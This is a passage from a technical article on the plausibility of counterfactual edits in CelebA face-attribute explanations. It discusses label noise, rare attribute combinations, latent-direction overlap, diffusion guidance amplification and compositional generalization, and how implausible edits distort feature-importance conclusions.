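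Wu and colleagues estimated how common such mistakes are. For 12 attributes that people can label consistently, two annotators checked at least 500 images with each original value and settled disagreements by consensus. Error rates differed greatly between positive and negative labels. Of the images that CelebA marks as having a beard, 39.2 percent had none, while 1.19 percent of those marked beardless had one. For baldness, 43.4 percent of the positive labels and 0.41 percent of the negative labels were wrong. Some of these errors may reflect different definitions, since Wu and colleagues attribute some of the facial-hair errors to short hair that only some people would call a beard.

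The beard estimate implies that about 10,600 images in the whole training split are labeled as having a beard but do not show one. Lipstick in fewer than 1 percent of these images would be enough to account for all 69 images that seem to combine lipstick with a beard.

The labels on the 545 images of men in lipstick are also doubtful. The audit estimated that 4.2 percent of "Male" labels are wrong, which would mean that about 3,500 images marked "Male" show women. If about 15 percent of these women wore lipstick, they would account for the whole group. They can't be typical of the women in the dataset, because lipstick appears on 81 percent of the faces not marked "Male". Perhaps annotators took them for men partly because most of them wore no lipstick.

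Errors in the lipstick label could also produce the entire group, if one in 155 of the images marked "Male" had a false lipstick label. That error rate is believable because the original lipstick labels conflict in about 3 percent of Wu and colleagues' duplicate pairs, although annotators may have been more careful with men.

Some mistakes also remove images from the group. For example, an annotator may mark a man in lipstick as a woman, which removes him from the count. The auditors checked 563 images without a "Male" label and found one that should have had it. If that rate held for the whole dataset, about 200 men would be missing, which is a lot compared with 545.

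CelebA has about 20 photographs per person on average, by MMLab's totals, so the nine test images of men in heavy makeup could all show the same man at the same event. *Bias Mimicking* excluded heavy makeup from its experiments because the group was so small and the labels were so noisy. In random samples, the faces with the label did not look clearly different from those without it.

Even if every label in the small groups were right, the pairs would still be far less common than independence predicts. False labels mostly add images to these groups, because there are so many more images outside them than inside. The true lifts are therefore probably lower than those in the table. But we can't tell from the counts whether CelebA contains 500 photographs of men in lipstick or only 50.

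### One edit can already make a rare combination

The inequality at the start compares all faces with lipstick to the smaller number that have both lipstick and a beard. But any edited face either has a beard or doesn't, even if the edit only adds lipstick. A single edit therefore always produces a combination of the new value and all the values it left unchanged.

Write $u$ for the values that stay the same, $e_0$ for the original value of the edited attribute and $e$ for its new value. Then

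$$\frac{P(e,u)}{P(e_0,u)}=\frac{P(e\mid u)}{P(e_0\mid u)}.$$

The overall frequency of $u$ cancels, so the result depends only on how common the new value is, compared with the old one, among faces that share the unedited values.

Lipstick is an example, with $u$ reduced to the "Male" label. About 0.65 percent of images marked "Male" have lipstick, so adding it to a typical man moves him to a group about 150 times smaller. About 81 percent of the other images have it, so the same single edit moves a woman without lipstick to a group about four times larger. The overall frequency of lipstick in CelebA is 47 percent, which is far from the rate in either group.

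The same formula covers a joint edit if $e$ stands for several new values at once. For both single and joint edits, plausibility depends on the probability of the whole resulting set of attributes. The number of edits is a rough guide to that probability, but making more edits can produce a more probable set.

### When a second edit helps

Suppose an investigator has added attribute $a$ and is considering adding $b$ as well. The second edit leads to a more common combination if images with $a$, $b$ and $u$ outnumber those with $a$ and $u$ but without $b$. For yes-or-no attributes, that means

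$$P(b\mid a,u)>\tfrac12.$$

The second edit makes the face more plausible if most faces that have the first attribute, and match the original in everything but the two edited attributes, also have the second.

Most attributes don't pass this test, which is why joint edits are usually less plausible. Only "No Beard", "Young" and "Attractive", out of CelebA's 40 attributes, appear in more than half of the training images. Adding any other attribute therefore moves a face from a majority to a minority, unless something else about the face makes that attribute likely. Eyeglasses appear in 6.5 percent of the training images and hats in 4.9 percent. If the two were independent of each other and of everything else, adding glasses would make a face's combination of attributes 14 times rarer, and adding a hat would make it another 19 times rarer. Together, the two edits would lower its probability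 by a factor of about 280, even without any negative association. A negative association between the added attributes, or between them and the rest of the face, would usually lower it further.

By the same arithmetic, removing both the hat and the glasses would make the combination about 280 times more common. So the rule that more edits make a face less plausible depends on starting with an ordinary face and adding unusual attributes. Many counterfactuals start with an ordinary face, because a photograph drawn at random from a dataset is likely to have common values for most attributes.

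Positive association is the other exception. Smiling and high cheekbones have a correlation of 0.683 in Park and He's audit, which implies these approximate counts over the whole dataset:

| | High cheekbones | No high cheekbones |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 78,900 | 18,800 |
| Not smiling | 13,300 | 91,600 |

If an unsmiling face without high cheekbones is edited to add only a smile, it joins a group of 18,800 images. Adding only high cheekbones puts it in a group of 13,300, and adding both puts it in a group of 78,900. The joint edit is therefore at least four times as plausible as either single edit. The test leads to the same conclusion, since 81 percent of smiling faces have high cheekbones and 86 percent of faces with high cheekbones are smiling.

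The physical reason for this is that a smile lifts the cheeks. Smiles may also have influenced the labels. High cheekbones were the attribute on which Wu and colleagues' two annotators agreed least, with different answers for 512 of 1,000 images. CelebA's own annotators may have marked cheekbones as high when they saw a smile. If so, the two labels partly describe the same thing, and an editor that adds a realistic smile will change both, even if the investigator asked only for the smile.

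Moustaches are a more extreme case. If an edit adds a moustache to a face labelled female, only about three training images have the resulting combination of labels, and some or all of those may be mislabelled. If the edit also changes the "Male" value, about 6,600 images match. Changing "Male" without adding a moustache would match about 61,600, so the joint edit has more matching images than adding the moustache alone, but fewer than changing "Male" alone.

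Changing "Male" as well makes the edit more plausible, but doing so convincingly means altering the jaw, the brow and often the hair, so the result is much farther from the original photograph. If the classifier under study predicts gender, a flipped prediction would also reveal little about the effect of the moustache. An investigator who wants to know what a moustache does by itself may have to accept the rare combination. Whether a generator can draw that combination cleanly is a separate problem.

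### Choosing which attributes to count

So far $u$ has stood for at most one attribute, which makes the counting easy. But each face in CelebA has 40 yes-or-no labels, which allow $2^{40}$ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and the dataset has only about 200,000 images.

*From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020) counted 115,114 attribute combinations in the dataset. The most common one occurs 358 times, in less than 0.2 percent of the images, and the average is fewer than two images per combination. Given these totals, at least 27,600 combinations must occur exactly once, so tens of thousands of unedited photographs would fail a plausibility test that required two images per combination.

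Changing one label of a face often produces a combination that no image in the dataset has. A count of zero is almost no evidence that the combination is implausible, because the dataset may just not include anyone with that exact mix of nose, hair and necklace.

Using fewer attributes helps, but most combinations can still be missing from the data. *Generative Models of Visually Grounded Imagination* used 18 visually distinctive attributes, and only 3,690 of the 262,144 possible combinations occurred in CelebA. With two or three attributes, there are enough examples of the combinations to use, but someone has to decide which attributes matter, and the answer can depend on that choice.

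Counts for pairs of attributes can mislead when an edit combines three. About 80 percent of CelebA faces with lipstick also have heavy makeup, so an investigator who looked only at that pair would add makeup to make a lipstick edit more plausible. But the correlation between heavy makeup and "Male" is −0.667, which implies about 220 images with both labels, and at most 245 allowing for rounding. Even if all of those men also wore lipstick, they would be fewer than half of the 520 to 570 men who do. Judging by the labels, then, adding heavy makeup to a man with lipstick produces a rarer combination, although it produces a more common one for CelebA faces in general. Both groups of men are small enough for labelling errors to change this result, so it is safer to treat it as a warning about pairwise counts than as a fact about men.

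Adding more detail to $u$ could raise the probability again. Lipstick may be fairly common among men with long hair, earrings and arched eyebrows, so a single edit that adds it to such a face might be quite plausible. CelebA probably has too few of these men to check this.

A statistical model can estimate the frequency of combinations that can't be counted directly by assuming that some attributes don't depend on others, but these assumptions need checking against the pairs that can be counted. The causal model in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* treats blond hair as independent of being male, an assumption that predicts seven times as many blond men as the training split contains.

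## What does a generator produce when asked for a combination it has rarely seen?

A generator's output for a rare combination depends on where the edit moves the latent code and on how much the generator could learn about the combination from its training images. Label counts can show that a combination is rare, but we can't predict the output from them.

### When two attributes share a direction

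Let the unit vectors $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the directions of two attributes in a GAN's latent space, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. A step of length $\alpha$ along $n_1$ also moves the latent code by $\alpha c$ along $n_2$. In Shen and colleagues' generator, the cosine between the eyeglasses and male directions was 0.52, so moving a code three units towards eyeglasses also moved it about one and a half units towards male.

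Their correction subtracts the shared part. Rescaled to unit length, the corrected direction is

$$m=\frac{n_1-c\,n_2}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

A step along $m$ leaves the code's position along $n_2$ unchanged, but it advances the code along $n_1$ by only $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ per unit. The investigator therefore needs a step $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times as long to move the code as far towards the attribute as a step along $n_1$ would. The step is 17 percent longer at a cosine of 0.52 and more than twice as long at 0.9.

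Directions for different attributes can overlap when those attributes are associated in the training data. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that 97 percent of blond samples in CelebA are female, so a direction fitted to blond hair can also encode gender.

If the latent space is Gaussian and the attributes have flat boundaries, there is an exact link between the angle separating two attribute directions and how often the attributes occur together. Positions along perpendicular directions are then statistically independent, so attributes with perpendicular directions would occur together as often as chance predicts. A generator that reproduced CelebA's association between lipstick and "Male" therefore couldn't have perpendicular directions for them. To match the roughly 545 images with both labels, the cosine between the directions would have to be about −0.98.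 A step towards lipstick would be almost exactly a step away from "Male", and removing the overlap would make the lipstick step about five times as long. Real generators fit these assumptions only loosely, so −0.98 is an illustration, not an estimate for StyleGAN. Still, it suggests that removing the overlap lengthens the step least for loosely related attributes and most for the rarest combinations.

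Overlap affects joint edits too. The shortest step that moves a code by $\alpha$ along both directions has length

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}}.$$

The step needed to change both attributes has length $1.41\alpha$ when their directions are perpendicular, $1.15\alpha$ when the cosine between them is 0.5, and $2\alpha$ when it is −0.5. Changing two attributes that tend to occur together takes a shorter step than changing two unrelated ones.

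### Long steps and typical codes

A random code of 512 normally distributed numbers has a length of about 22.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Suppose each edit is a step of length 3 at right angles to the original code. The lengths then follow from Pythagoras' theorem:

| Edit | Total movement | New length | Standard deviations above typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 3 | 22.8 | 0.3 |
| Four steps, all perpendicular to each other | 6 | 23.4 | 1.1 |
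| Four steps in the same direction | 12 | 25.6 | 4.2 |
| One step, made five times as long to remove overlap | 15 | 27.1 | 6.4 |

By this measure, editing four unrelated attributes is harmless, since about one in eight random codes has a length of at least 23.4. Exaggerating one attribute fourfold is much worse.

But a code's length doesn't show how far it moved in each direction. If the original code was near zero along all four perpendicular directions, the edited code is three standard deviations out in all of them. Only about one random code in 300 billion is that far out in all four. Shrinking an overlong code doesn't solve the problem either. The code of length 25.6, scaled back to 22.6, still lies 10.6 units out along the edited direction, where random codes rarely go beyond 3 or 4.

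Even an unedited random code can produce a bad image, as in the faulty faces that Shen and colleagues collected. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to diffusion editors, which change the denoising process instead of taking one step through a Gaussian latent space, so the evidence for those editors has to come from experiments.

### A pasted beard and a missing one

When editing an image towards a rare combination of attributes, a generator may draw the new attribute with visible artifacts, change other attributes along with it, or leave it out. Oueslati and colleagues got both artifacts and omission when they asked two diffusion methods to add a beard to a face labelled female.

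The paper's own method, C-VCE, has a layer of attribute probabilities inside the denoising network. The network estimates these probabilities from the noisy image and passes them to the part that predicts the noise. To add a beard, the user overwrites the beard value with 1 at each denoising step. The network learned from the training images how to use the values in this layer, including which ones occur together.

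The comparison method, L-DVCE, has no such layer. It steers denoising with a classifier's gradient and adds a penalty for moving away from the original image. The gradient pushes the image towards whatever raises the classifier's score, however rare the resulting face is.

| Measure | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, general CelebA benchmark | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| Flip rate, adding a beard to faces labelled female | 74.8% | 1.3% |
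| Edited images in which a face detector failed, general benchmark | 3.84% | 2.44% |
| Average pixel change, general benchmark | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |

On the general benchmark, the two methods succeeded about equally often, and C-VCE changed the images less. On the beard test, L-DVCE added facial hair with visible artifacts, while C-VCE left the faces beardless and almost unchanged.

C-VCE did alter the photographs in the beard test, with an average pixel change of 0.0182. That is slightly more than on the general benchmark, where nearly all its edits worked. Some of the change probably comes from encoding and decoding the photograph, which alters an image even when the edit does nothing. The settings may also have differed, since the beard examples that Oueslati and colleagues show use a guidance strength of 5, while the general benchmark used 3.

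Oueslati and colleagues count the missing beards as a success because C-VCE has learned CelebA's correlations, but this treats a rare combination as if it were impossible. Another explanation is that CelebA has so few images labelled as bearded women that the network had almost nothing to learn from. We can't tell from a flip rate of 1.3 percent whether the model has learned something true about faces or has never learned to draw a bearded woman. In either case, an investigator who wanted to know how a beard affects the classifier gets no counterfactual.

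L-DVCE also produces artifacts on ordinary requests. At the benchmark setting, its smile edits flipped 99.8 percent of predictions, and sFID, a variant of FID, was 11.65. When Oueslati and colleagues raised its strength until every edit flipped the prediction, sFID rose above 24, white patches appeared and the faces became harder to recognise. Too much strength can therefore cause artifacts by itself, and a rare combination may make them worse by requiring more strength.

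Omission also occurs in models that generate images from a written description. *RADIANCE* (2026) calls the cause "prior dominance". In its example, a model can draw a dolphin and can draw thorns, but the usual look of a dolphin suppresses the thorns when a prompt asks for both. *DCR* (2026) describes a similar failure, "compositional collapse", in which denoising drifts from the requested scene towards a more common one. One of its test prompts is a rainbow at night. In both accounts, training on common images makes the model less likely to produce the requested combination, even when it can produce each part separately.

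### Other attributes that change along with the edit

A generator can also change a second attribute along with the requested one, so that the final combination is common. Oueslati and colleagues report that when they used C-VCE to change faces to male, it kept long hair but removed makeup. They attribute this to the training data, CelebA, which includes men with long hair but in which makeup is strongly associated with faces labelled female. The edited face is more typical of CelebA, but an investigator cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the change of gender or to the missing makeup.

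Edits for age can add facial hair. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, which proposes a method meant to prevent such changes, shows women's faces that ACE had edited to look older, some with dark patches on the chin. The paper attributes the patches to an association between beards and age among the men in the data. The patches are an artifact because they are badly drawn, and an unintended attribute change because they are traces of a beard that nobody requested.

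The paper gives no count of the patches, and its examples were chosen to show a competitor's weakness. The paper does report that on CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA, ACE's age edits changed an average of 5.73 other attributes, while its smile edits changed 2.76. Some of the difference is reasonable, because older people often have greyer hair or less of it, but a beard on a woman is harder to defend as part of ageing.

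### Guidance that strengthens everything

Unintended changes can also come from the way a diffusion model applies an edit, even when the attributes are only weakly associated. Many diffusion editors use classifier-free guidance. During training, the denoising network sometimes receives a list of attribute values $a$ and sometimes an empty list $\varnothing$. At each step of an edit, the method computes both predictions of the noise, $\epsilon(x_t,a)$ and $\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)$, and exaggerates the difference between them:

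$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}}=\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)+\omega\left[\epsilon(x_t,a)-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\right].$$

A weight of $\omega=1$ adds no guidance. A larger weight makes the image match the list more strongly.

The list contains every attribute, including those the investigator wants to leave unchanged. Someone who changes "not smiling" to "smiling" and raises $\omega$ to get a clearer smile also strengthens "male" or "young" if those are on the list. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied this effect, which they call attribute amplification, in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*. In one of their examples, a strongly guided smile edit made a person look older and added glasses. Glasses weren't on the list, but if that person's label was "not young", strengthening it could have added them, since glasses are more common on older faces.

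Their remedy divides the attributes into groups and gives each group its own weight:

$$\epsilon_{\text{factored}}=\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)+\sum_{m}\omega_m\left[\epsilon(x_t,a^{(m)})-\epsilon(x_t,\varnothing)\right],$$

where $a^{(m)}$ keeps only the values in group $m$ and blanks out the rest. Most of their experiments use two groups, one for the attributes the edit should affect and one for those it should not. The diffusion model needs no retraining, but each step takes three network evaluations instead of two.

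They tested this on CelebA-HQ at 64 by 64 pixels, with "Smiling", "Male" and "Young" as the attributes. A separate classifier scored the edited faces, and the measure was how well its scores separated faces meant to have an attribute from faces meant to lack it. Guessing gives 50 and perfect separation 100. These are the results for edits to "Smiling":

| Guidance | Smiling | Male | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
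| None | 86.5 | 96.9 | 78.6 |
| One weight of 3 for all attributes | 98.8 | 99.9 | 90.3 |
| Weight of 3 for "Smiling", 1.2 for the others | 99.6 | 95.4 | 77.6 |

With a single weight, the score for "Young" rose by 11.7 points, nearly as much as the 12.3 points for the attribute being edited. Using separate weights made the smile slightly clearer, and the score for "Young" changed little. Separate weights also made edits easier to undo. When Xia and colleagues added or removed a smile and then reversed the edit, the average pixel error was 0.177 with separate weights, down from 0.263 with a single weight. The FID of the edited images also fell, from 21.3 to 19.6.

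The effect was at least as strong in medical images. Editing the patient's sex in chest X-rays with a single weight of 3 raised the score for sex by 7.5 points and the average score for the other attributes by 10.7. With separate weights, the gains were 7.6 and 0.6.

The factored version can err in the other direction. For edits to "Young", it raised the target score by 25.3 points, compared with 15.4 for a single weight, but the score for "Male" fell from 95.7 to 90.0. Some edited faces must have become less clearly male or female, which is also unintended. When comparing methods, Xia and colleagues treat a lower score change on the untouched attributes as better, so a fall like this would count in the method's favour, although a change close to zero would be a better goal.

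The formula assumes the groups are independent once the noisy image is known, which is a more serious limit for rare combinations. Xia and colleagues advise putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group, where they share one weight again. They chose their three face attributes partly because they were loosely related, with the strongest correlation, −0.33, between "Male" and "Young". Lipstick and "Male" are far more strongly associated, so anyone following the advice would probably group them together, and the amplification would return.

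### Attributes that never appeared together in training

In CelebA, it is hard to tell a missing combination from a rare or mislabelled one. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a dataset, leaving out chosen combinations, and checking whether a model trained on the rest can produce them.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, tested this with small pictures of simple shapes. They trained diffusion models from scratch on some pairings of attribute values, such as a colour with a shape, and then requested the pairings they had left out. Every individual value appeared somewhere in training, so only the pairing was new. They checked whether each value was right using simple measurements of the pictures, such as the nearest matching colour.

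The models usually succeeded once they had trained on enough other pairings:

| Pair | Value checked | 25% of pairings in training | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2% | 37.7% | 97.4% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9% | 54.6% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26.2% | 50.5% | 72.3% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3% | 13.7% | 10.0% |

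Shape and count was the only pair that didn't improve. Most of those pictures contained touching objects, which the measurement merged into one, so the figures may understate how many shapes the model drew correctly.

Increasing the variety of pairings while keeping the total number of images fixed improved results, but adding more images of the same pairings gave no consistent improvement. In further tests of colour and shape, Sethi and colleagues found accuracy near 40 percent when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, and 100 percent when it had appeared in six or more.

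This suggests that a generator may draw lipstick on men poorly. A CelebA label has only two values, and nearly all the lipstick images have the same value for "Male", so the generator has few examples from which to learn to draw lipstick independently of gender. More photographs of women in lipstick would not help much if the same rule holds for faces. But lipstick in CelebA appears with many kinds of hair, lighting and expression, which might help the generator treat it as a separate feature. Sethi and colleagues leave open how far their findings apply to natural images.

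The positions of the two attributes in the picture also seem to matter. In *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on pictures of rooms generated by a text-to-image model. In the harder version of the experiment, one collection contained mostly empty rooms, another mostly rooms with a couch, and a third mostly rooms with a second object. About 1.7 percent of each collection showed both objects. To request both objects, they added the model's predictions for each one and subtracted its prediction for empty rooms.

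When the second object was a painting, some pictures contained both it and the couch, though often only one appeared. When it was a coffee table, the couch and table never appeared together in the samples shown, and the rooms were badly warped. Soiffer and colleagues point out that a painting hangs on the wall, away from the couch, while a table needs some of the same floor space. The same reasoning suggests that lipstick and a beard, which meet around the mouth, should be harder to combine than lipstick and a hat, though none of these studies tested that on faces.

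Soiffer and colleagues also tried a known correction, which generates several candidate pictures in parallel and repeatedly favours those that fit the requested combination. When rooms with both objects were common in training, it produced the couch and the table together. When such rooms were rare, it tended to worsen the warping. A simpler experiment with two-dimensional Gaussian distributions suggests why. With exact formulas in place of a trained network, the distance from the correct distribution was about 0.11, with or without the correction. With a network trained on 10,000 samples, the distance was 0.39, and the strongest correction raised it to 2.82. The network's predictions were unreliable where it had few training examples, and the correction amplified those errors. They limit their conclusion to standard diffusion models and suggest that models designed for combining objects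 might do better.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, described CelebA photos of real faces by 14 yes-or-no attributes, trained a diffusion model on 51 combinations and held out another 23. To produce a held-out combination, they tried requesting the most similar training combination or a blend of the three most similar. With both of these simple methods, the images drifted towards other attribute combinations.

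Their own method starts from one real photograph with the held-out combination. It searches the model's learned distribution for typical images near that photograph, merges the most relevant ones, and uses the result to steer the denoising. This lowered the FID against other photographs of the same combination to 140.3, from 199.5 for the most similar trained combination. About 75 percent of the generated faces fell close to real ones, but they covered only 9 percent of the real faces' variety, or 16.8 percent with a fine-tuned version. The diffusion model had therefore learned something useful about combinations missing from its training, but the method needed an example photograph to make use of it. An investigator who wants to generate a man in lipstick may first need a real photograph of one.

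*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers held out more of them, whatever the size of the dataset, with spatial relations affected most. The paper argues that earlier successes came from tests with a single object and smoothly varying attributes, where training densely covers the possible combinations. These results fit Sethi and colleagues' finding that the variety of pairings mattered more than the number of images.

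Blond men, who are rare but not absent in CelebA, are an intermediate case. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, a method that combines directions for separate attributes produced blond men with 68.4 percent accuracy, as judged by a classifier, compared with 46.7 percent for an earlier method. Across eight combinations of gender with hair colour or age, the new method averaged 89.7 percent and the earlier one 78.8 percent. The new method reached 100 percent for young women and for old men. Better steering therefore recovered much of what the earlier method missed, but accuracy for blond men remained well below average.

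The training objective can also affect how well a generator produces new combinations. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) finds that objectives based on discrete categories make generators worse at this, and tests whether adding a continuous objective helps. C-VCE already trains its denoising network with a continuous objective, so this problem is unlikely to explain its missing beards.

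## How does an implausible counterfactual distort what the explanation shows?

When an edited face is badly rendered or shows a rare combination of attributes, a flipped label can give the wrong impression of what the classifier relies on.

### Lipstick or strangeness

If the generator smears the mouth while adding lipstick, the classifier's new label could be due to the lipstick or to the image being unlike its training photographs. Jeanneret and colleagues want realistic counterfactuals for this reason. They write that when an edit introduces out-of-distribution artifacts, it is hard to tell whether the inserted object or the shift in distribution flipped the decision.

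A control image can help show whether an editing artifact alone could flip the label. The investigator could run the same editor at the same strength but keep the natural colour of the lips, which would produce the smear without the lipstick. If the label still flips, the smear is enough to explain the flip.

There is no such control for a clean picture of a man in lipstick, because the combination itself makes the picture rare. Removing the lipstick or replacing the man with a woman also removes the rarity. The investigator can only try faces that are rare for reasons unrelated to gender, such as people wearing both a hat and glasses. If the classifier also labels men in that group as female, it may be defaulting to "female" on unfamiliar images.

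### Where training hardly constrains the classifier

CelebA's labels imply about 545 images of men in lipstick, which is 0.27 percent of the dataset. Two classifiers that disagreed on all of these images and no others would differ in overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. We can therefore learn almost nothing from overall accuracy about how a classifier handles men in lipstick. It has to extrapolate from other faces because the dataset has so few images like these.

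Statisticians know this problem from permutation importance, a common way to measure how much a model relies on a feature. The analyst shuffles one column of a table, so that each row gets another row's value, and measures how much the model's error grows:

$$\text{VI}_j=\sum_i\left[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\right].$$

Here $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with a shuffled value for feature $j$, and $L$ is the error. Like an attribute edit, shuffling changes only one feature, whether or not the result makes sense. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

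Hooker and Mentch simulated data in which the right answer was known. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, and the first five features all had a weight of 1. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. When the first two features were given a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked everything correctly, because they apply the same straight-line relationship everywhere.

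A simpler simulation shows that the error comes from predicting where there is little data. Hooker and Mentch used two correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. Because of the correlation, the data lay along a diagonal and the off-diagonal corners were almost empty. They trained 100 small neural networks, whose predictions varied much more from network to network away from the diagonal. In random forests, each tree based its predictions for the empty corners on data from one end of the diagonal or the other, so the irrelevant feature seemed to matter. Retraining a network several times would reveal the variation in its predictions, but the forests' error is a consistent bias, so agreement between retrained models doesn't rule it out.

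Hooker and Mentch say that the counterfactual explanations of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell may have similar problems, but they didn't test this. Work on image classifiers makes such problems likely. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) considers training sets in which a second attribute always accompanies the label. A classifier that relies entirely on the second attribute then fits the training data as well as any other. *Detecting Underspecification with Local Ensembles* (2019) builds such sets from CelebA. One of them keeps an image only if its "Male" and "Eyeglasses" labels match, so all the men wear glasses and none of the women do. Half of the test images break this pattern, and the paper treats them as a blind spot, where the training data may not determine what the classifier should predict. Lipstick doesn't separate men from women quite so completely, but the 545 doubtful images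 constrain a classifier very little.

To avoid implausible rows, Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing a feature's new value from those that are likely given the other features, or retraining the model without the feature. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) refine the first idea in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They put each feature on a normal scale, predict it from the others, and shuffle only what the prediction leaves unexplained. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the old ones if a Gaussian copula (a normal distribution with each axis stretched) describes the data.

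The same rule would put lipstick on about one man in 155, according to CelebA's labels. This avoids extrapolation by rarely testing the classifier on men in lipstick, but it also changes what the measure means. Hooker and Mentch found that restricted measures lower the importance of correlated features, since each adds little information beyond the others. Lipstick could therefore get a low score even if the classifier depends on it heavily.

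### The jaw changed too

Suppose an edit meant to add lipstick also softens the jaw. The classifier's "female" score rises by 0.40, with 0.05 due to the lipstick and 0.35 to the jaw. Someone who doesn't know the jaw changed will attribute the whole 0.40 to the lipstick.

This mistake can be hardest to notice when the image looks most natural, because the softer jaw also makes the face more typical of CelebA. Selecting edits for realism could therefore favour misleading ones. Comparing the change in the other attributes with the change in the intended one can reveal the problem, but only if the jaw is among the attributes measured.

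Some editing instructions explicitly allow changes beyond the target attribute. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edits the face in a photograph to change the person's apparent demographic group while keeping the scene fixed, but its prompt allows hairstyle and accessories to change if the edited face needs it to look coherent. This is sensible if the aim is a believable person of another gender, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of any single feature, because changing hair often changes a gender classifier's output.

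Generating the whole image makes it even harder to tell which feature changed a classifier's output. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) ran gender classifiers on faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a text-to-image model. InsightFace correctly classified 84.8 percent of the "happy" women but only 28.5 percent of the "unhappy" ones, and DeepFace correctly classified 68.7 and 11.3 percent. The classifiers may mistake a frown for a male trait, but the generator may also have given the unhappy women shorter hair, heavier brows or less makeup, and the accuracy figures can't separate these possibilities.

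A prediction can be credited to the wrong feature even when no generator is involved. Researchers had reported that software could predict gender from the texture of the iris. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (2017) found visible cosmetics in just over 60 percent of the women's iris images and in none of the men's. A neural network trained on the images was more accurate on women with cosmetics than on women without them, so some of the gender information attributed to the iris probably came from mascara.

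### Averages that count rare faces too heavily

Researchers often summarise many edits with one number, such as the average change in the classifier's score. If group $g$ gets weight $w_g$ and the edit changes its score by $\Delta_g$, the average is $\sum_g w_g\Delta_g$. The choice of weights can affect this average more than the classifier does.

Take some invented numbers. Adding lipstick shifts the "female" score by 0.05 when the result is a common kind of face and by 0.60 when it is a rare one. With equal weights the average is

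$$0.5\times0.05+0.5\times0.60=0.325.$$

If common faces make up 98 percent of the images the classifier will see and rare ones 2 percent, it is

$$0.98\times0.05+0.02\times0.60=0.061.$$

Both calculations are correct, but only the second describes lipstick's typical effect on the images in use. Rare faces contribute 92 percent of the first average and 20 percent of the second.

Editing a random sample of photographs doesn't produce the right weights either. About 106,900 CelebA images lack the lipstick label, and 78 percent of them are marked "Male" because most of the women already wear lipstick. Adding lipstick to all of these faces would therefore produce mostly men in lipstick. With the same invented effects, the average would be 0.48. Only 0.6 percent of real CelebA images with lipstick are marked "Male", and weighting by that share gives 0.053.

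Reversing the edit mostly avoids the problem. If the investigator removes lipstick from real photographs of people wearing it, nearly all the faces are women's, and women without lipstick are common in CelebA. This answers the slightly different question of how much lipstick contributes to the predictions on people who wear it. Someone who wants to know about men should report results for men separately, regardless of the average. The 2026 work on face-only edits similarly separates images whose edited gender matches the body and clothes from images where it doesn't.

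### Sufficiency and necessity scores

All four distortions can affect the results of *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, by Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022). The paper uses the six attributes in its causal model, including heavy makeup, baldness, moustaches and being male, to explain a classifier that predicts CelebA's "Attractive" label.

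Write $y$ for the output "attractive" and $\hat y$ for "not attractive", and $a$ and $\hat a$ for the presence and absence of an attribute $A$. The subscript $A\leftarrow a$ means that an edit has set the attribute to $a$. The two scores are

$$\text{NEC}=P(\hat y_{A\leftarrow\hat a}\mid a,y),\qquad \text{SUF}=P(y_{A\leftarrow a}\mid\hat a,\hat y).$$

Necessity is the share of faces with the attribute and labeled attractive that lose that label when the edit removes the attribute. Sufficiency is the share of faces without the attribute and labeled unattractive that gain the attractive label when the edit adds the attribute. Alipour and colleagues increase and decrease each attribute, which gives four scores per attribute. For example, a high necessity score for increasing baldness means attractive faces often lose the label when the edit makes them balder.

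A small network called a shift predictor makes the edits. It takes a latent code $z$ for the StyleGAN2 generator and a list of requested attribute values, and returns a new code $\hat z$. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_a+\gamma\lVert\hat z-z\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal L_a$ is low if an attribute classifier finds the requested values in the new image, and the second term keeps the new code near the old one.

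The training algorithm draws each requested value independently, with probability one half, so a quarter of all requests combine a moustache with "not male". CelebA's training split has about three examples of that combination. The attribute classifier was trained on CelebA, so it has to extrapolate when it scores whether the shift predictor has met such a request. The shift predictor could learn to produce whatever gets a high moustache score on a woman's face, whether or not a person would see a moustache.

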